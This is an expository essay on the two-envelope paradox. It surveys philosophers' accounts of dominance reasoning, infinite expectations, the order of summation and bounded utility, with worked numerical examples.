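Under Broome's doubling prior, a player who finds $8 expects $8.80 from the other envelope, and she also expects to gain at any other amount. By dominance reasoning, she should therefore swap without looking. But for any given amount, both envelopes have the same chance of holding it, so swapping a sealed one should make no difference. These conclusions conflict even though she has the odds right.

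### The same gains in three orders

Under this prior, the envelopes hold $1 and $2 a third of the time. In half of these games you have the $1 and gain a dollar by switching, and in the other half you have the $2 and lose a dollar. The pair therefore contributes a gain and a loss of 16.7 cents each to the average. The next pair, $2 and $4, contributes 22.2 cents each way, and each later pair contributes a third more than the one before it.

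If you add up these contributions pair by pair, each pair sums to zero, and so does the total. In dominance reasoning, you instead group them by the amount in your envelope, so you add each loss to the gain from the next larger pair.

| Your envelope holds | Loss, if B is half | Gain, if B is double | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | none | 16.7¢ | 16.7¢ |
| $2 | 16.7¢ | 22.2¢ | 22.2¢ |
| $4 | 22.2¢ | 29.6¢ | 29.6¢ |
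| $8 | 29.6¢ | 39.5¢ | 39.5¢ |

The gain is larger than the loss in every row. The total net gain over all amounts up to 2^N dollars is (1/6)(4/3)^N dollars, which is about $53 for N = 20, more than $16,000 for N = 40, and grows without limit. If you group the terms by the amount in the other envelope instead, the signs reverse and the total falls without limit.

The order of addition doesn't affect the sum of a finite list, or of an infinite one whose gains and losses each have a finite total. Here both totals are infinite. Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, compares this to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which seems to equal 0 if you bracket it as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … and 1 if you bracket it as 1 − (1 − 1) − (1 − 1) − …. The series has no sum, and in his view the expected gain from swapping a sealed envelope is also undefined. He treats dominance reasoning as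 an indirect way of choosing one grouping, so he thinks it gives no reason to swap.

Norton still accepts the expected gain at each known amount. Suppose you look and find $16 while the other player privately finds $32. You expect to gain $1.60 by swapping and she expects to gain $3.20, though one of you must lose. Both of you are right given what you know, because you are allowing for $8 or $32 in her envelope and she is allowing for $16 or $64 in yours. If you had called out "$16" before she looked, she would have known that she held $8 or $32. She would have refused to trade because her envelope was worth $17.60 on average. Looking breaks the symmetry between the players, so an expected gain at every known amount is compatible with no gain from swapping sealed envelopes.

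### From no answer to indifference

If the expected gain from swapping is undefined, the argument for swapping fails, but that doesn't show that the envelopes are equally good. Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, accept this and say that standard decision theory doesn't rank swapping against keeping in such cases.

Dietrich and List (2005), in *The Two-Envelope Paradox: An Axiomatic Approach*, fill the gap with a principle that does not use expectations. If two gambles give every payoff the same probability, you should be indifferent between them, because if payoffs are all you care about, you have no basis for preferring one. The sealed envelopes meet this condition. Once you have looked inside your envelope, you should swap under the ordinary rule of maximising a finite expectation.

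These two rules contradict each other only if dominance reasoning connects them, so Dietrich and List reject that reasoning. They suggest keeping a stricter rule, state-wise dominance, under which you prefer B if B is better in every complete state of the world. "You hold $2" isn't a complete state, because the other envelope might hold $1 or $4, and swapping is worse if it holds $1. The stricter rule therefore never justifies swapping, but it still justifies preferring a gamble plus an extra dollar to the gamble alone, even when both have infinite expectation.

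In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) explore a conflict between state-wise dominance and the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall. Their paradoxes concern worlds with infinitely many people rather than two players with envelopes.

### Two envelopes with nothing in common

In *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, Chalmers (2002) makes the two amounts independent by filling each envelope with the winnings from a separate St Petersburg game, where prizes start at $2. Whatever amount you find in your envelope, the other still has an infinite expectation, so you would rather have it. If you had looked in the other envelope instead, you would prefer your own for the same reason.

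This version involves no doubling or halving, so a mistake about the odds can't explain the paradox. The only doubtful step left is from "better given each amount" to "better without looking", which Chalmers concludes is invalid in general. You will always want another try once you know what you have, but it doesn't follow that you should want one beforehand.

He expects dominance reasoning to fail wherever the same gains and losses can be grouped one way so that every group is positive and another way so that every group is negative. It may be safe when all the expectations are finite, and plausibly in some infinite cases too. He leaves open how weak a restriction would be enough to make it safe.

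Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, identifies five ways to complete the argument for swapping when expectations are infinite. One mistakenly infers that E(B) is greater than E(A) by comparing two infinite sums term by term. The other four need an extra decision rule, and he thinks the paradox is a reason to doubt each rule. One rule is dominance reasoning, and another says to swap if the value you now expect to place on swapping once you have looked is positive. Ackermans denies that this value, which concerns what you will want later, is the expected gain from swapping now. He proves that the expected gain is either zero or undefined.

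Under a third rule, from the philosopher Alan Hájek, you should not choose an option if you are certain that a rational future self will wish you had chosen the other. Ackermans says that this rule leads directly to swapping, but it does so only if you will look in your original envelope whatever you choose. If you will look only in the envelope you end up with, you would regret either choice, and Hájek makes an exception for cases in which both options have this defect.

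### Can one order of addition be the right one?

Clark and Shackel think infinity alone does not explain the paradox. In one of their priors, X is $1 with probability 1/6, $2 with probability 1/3, $4 with probability 11/48 and $8 with probability 25/192. After the first, the probability of each amount 2^n is half the previous probability plus (1/4)^n. Swapping has a higher expectation at every amount, but the advantage shrinks quickly. If you add the expected gains by the amount in your envelope, the running total goes from 8 cents to 33, 46 and 52, and levels off at 7/12 of a dollar, or about 58 cents. Grouping them by the amount in the other envelope gives a loss of 58 cents, and grouping them by pair of envelopes gives zero.

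The expected amount in each envelope is still infinite under this prior, but the average gain of 58 cents is finite, so an objection to infinite averages alone doesn't rule it out. Clark and Shackel choose zero because of the partial sums, the totals you have after finitely many steps. If you add by pairs, every partial sum includes each gain together with its matching loss, whereas adding by your own envelope always leaves one gain without its matching loss. They argue that only adding by pairs respects the symmetry of the game.

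Meacham and Weisberg reply that this assumes the conclusion. Everyone agrees that the complete list has a loss to match every gain. The dispute is over whether each gain and its matching loss belong together in the partial sums, and a person who preferred another order would have no reason to agree that they do. They add that if symmetry can settle the matter, it already shows that the envelopes are equally good, so the sum is unnecessary.

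Clark and Shackel (2003), in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, answer that the right order of adding depends on how the money got into the envelopes. They compare the original game with a variant in which someone first draws A and then makes B double or half of A, using the odds the prior gives for that amount. They say that in the variant swapping does gain 58 cents on average, and that adding by A is correct because A came first.

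Each pair of amounts has the same probability in both games, which is a problem for this answer. In the original, you hold $2 and the other envelope holds $4 with probability 1/6. In the variant, A holds $2 with probability 1/4, and B then holds double with probability 2/3, so the probability is again 1/6. A and B still have identical distributions, so Dietrich and List's principle implies that you should be indifferent in the variant too. A player who started with B could also calculate an expected gain from swapping it for A.

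In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) show how a player could lose money this way. Bill owns a lottery ticket, A, which will pay $1, $2, $4 or some higher power of 2, with probabilities that eventually fall by a quarter at each step. For one cent he may trade it for ticket B. If A pays $1, B will pay $2. Otherwise B will pay double A with probability 3/7 and half of A with probability 4/7. Whatever A is worth, Bill expects to gain by trading, so he accepts. The officials then offer him, for another cent, a "very special ticket" that stands in the same relation to B as B does to A. He accepts again and receives ticket A, so he has paid two cents to end up with the ticket he started with. Clark and Shackel could say that the second trade was a mistake because A came first, but Bill can't tell this from the odds he was given.

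The two sides also disagree about a player who has looked in her envelope. Clark and Shackel say she should be indifferent unless she finds $1, because always swapping has no average gain over many games. Meacham and Weisberg say she should swap. Under Broome's prior, if she finds $8, the other envelope can hold only $4 or $16, so she has just two possibilities to average and the order of addition no longer matters.

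Meacham and Weisberg are right that looking in the envelope can help, and the totals in the table above show by how much. A player who looks and swaps only when she finds $8 or less gains an average of 39.5 cents per game, which is an ordinary finite expectation. A cut-off of $16 would gain her more, and $32 more still. There is no best cut-off, but if she swaps whatever she finds, looking gives her no advantage.

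### Dominance reasoning or the player's preferences?

The examples so far treat dominance reasoning as the faulty step. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that the fault may lie in the preferences of a player who values every extra dollar equally, without limit. They call the relevant form of dominance reasoning the Countable Sure Thing Principle, after the statistician Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle, which covers only finitely many cases.

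In their example, Lin owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers her a ticket for another such game plus $100, and she pays $50 for a ride to make the trade. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home without trading. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid. By following her preferences at each step, she guarantees that she ends up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home.

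One standard argument for Savage's principle is that people who violate it can choose a plan that is certain to do worse than another available plan. Russell and Isaacs point out that the same argument supports the infinite version. A player who satisfies that version can't want to swap at every amount, because she would then have to prefer B to A and, by the same reasoning, A to B.

Arntzenius and colleagues resist such conclusions because they regard upper limits on utility, and bans on decisions with infinitely many options, as ad hoc and acceptable only as a last resort. They hold that if each of a person's choices is rational, decision theory gives no further grounds for criticising the sequence. On this view, a player who loses money over two rounds is rational, and loses because she can't bind her future self. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence doesn't depend on infinity, and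 would equally excuse people who violate Savage's principle in finite cases. So anyone who accepts that principle because it protects people from sure losses needs some other reason to reject the infinite version.

### How much does a limit on utility help?

A bounded utility function prevents the conflict because expected utility is always finite, so the gains and losses have to cancel. Suppose money is worth its face value to you up to $1,024 and anything beyond this adds nothing. Under Broome's doubling prior, you would still swap at every amount below $1,024 and be indifferent at every amount above it. At exactly $1,024 you would keep your envelope, since swapping can't improve your position and may lose you half your money. You hold that amount in about one game in 138, and the average loss from swapping there cancels all the gains from the smaller amounts. The drawback of the limit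 is that once you had $1,024, you would refuse to risk a dollar on a 99% chance of a billion.

Logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, also blocks Broome's money example, because it makes the gain from doubling your money equal to the loss from halving it. But the paradox returns if the prizes grow faster. Suppose the possible amounts are $2, $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, each the square of the previous one, with the same probabilities as before. Measured by their base-2 logarithms, these amounts are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on units of utility. A player who finds $256 has 8 units and expects 8.8 from the other envelope. Any utility function without an upper limit allows a similar example, provided the prizes can be chosen to match.

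Powers (2015), in *Paradox-Proof Utility Functions for Heavy-Tailed Payoffs*, works out exact conditions, in response to the question Chalmers left open. Write u(y) for the utility of having y dollars. For Broome's doubling prior, the condition is that

(3/5)u(y/2) + (2/5)u(2y) ≤ u(y)

for at least one amount y above $1. In other words, there must be some amount at which you wouldn't prefer to swap. For continuous amounts, the corresponding condition has to hold over some range.

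This condition doesn't require utility to be bounded or expected utility to be finite. Powers gives an example for continuous amounts in which utility is −1/y between 50 cents and $3 and rises in a straight line above $3, so expected utility is infinite. Under Broome's continuous prior, a player with this utility function would keep any amount between $1 and $1.50, so not every amount favours swapping.

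But the conflict returns if you divide the possibilities differently. If this player learns only that her envelope holds at most $6, she would swap, because gains and losses cancel for every pair in which both amounts are within that limit, and hers is the smaller amount in the remaining pairs. She would also swap if she learned an exact amount above $6, because her utility is linear over both possible results. These cases cover every possibility, so dominance reasoning again favours swapping a sealed envelope.

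For Chalmers's independent envelopes, Powers finds that finite expected utility is necessary and sufficient to avoid the paradox. With the priors he considers, utility has to grow more slowly than a certain power of the amount of money. If enormous prizes are more likely, utility has to grow even more slowly, and only a bounded utility function avoids the paradox however likely those prizes are.

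Even when payoffs are limited, the paradox can still arise for players who use other decision rules. Dietrich and List describe envelopes that may hold any two fractions between 0 and 1, with the same distribution for each envelope. After looking, a player who judges options by their worst possible result would always keep her envelope, because the other might hold almost nothing, while one who judges by the best possible result would always swap. Both players would be indifferent before looking because the envelopes are symmetric.

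### When everything is finite

Gill calls bounded utility a "too cheap" way out, because averages can mislead a player even when everything is finite. If you cut Broome's prior off at n = 10, so that the smaller amount is at most $1,024, and rescale the probabilities, swapping still has a higher expectation at every amount from $1 to $1,024. It loses only at $2,048, which must be the larger amount and occurs in about 0.3% of games. Swapping then loses $1,024, which averages to $2.99 per game across all games. This cancels the gains from all the other amounts, as the loss at the top amount did with ten equally likely amounts.

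A player who always swaps has about a 75% chance of never holding $2,048 in a hundred games. If she never does, she can expect to gain about $3 a game and might reasonably conclude that swapping works. Gill therefore thinks that philosophers who use the envelopes to test theories of unbounded utility are "barking up a completely wrong tree".

His objection gives a good reason to distrust an average that depends on very rare outcomes, but it doesn't explain the conflict under the full prior, because a cut-off removes that conflict. With a cut-off, a player who found $2,048 would keep it, so dominance reasoning doesn't apply, and the expected gain from swapping a sealed envelope is exactly zero.
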